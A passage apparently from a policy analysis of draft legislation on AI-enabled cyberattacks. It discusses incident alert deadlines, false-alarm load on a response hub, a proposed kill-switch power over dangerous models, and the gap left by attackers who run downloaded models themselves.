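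The legislature could require developers to send an automatic alert within one hour whenever an attack appears to be under way, and details within 24 hours. The alert would contain only a few facts, such as the software involved and the addresses of suspicious servers. Such a rule would produce many false alarms. If ten developers each sent one a day, the hub's duty officer would assess 70 a week and might overlook a real attack. To limit the harm from false alarms, the hub could first ask recipients to take steps they can easily reverse, such as blocking a server for an hour.

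Stopping the attack may require more power than the draft gives the hub. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. But officials must know whose model is responsible to give such an order, and in July nobody knew until a week after the break-in ended.

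Even that power fails if the attacker runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because the developer cannot switch the model off and may never learn of the attack. The hub could warn possible victims and find someone to help them, but only if the first victim reports the attack. The draft places no duty to report on a victim that is not a covered developer.
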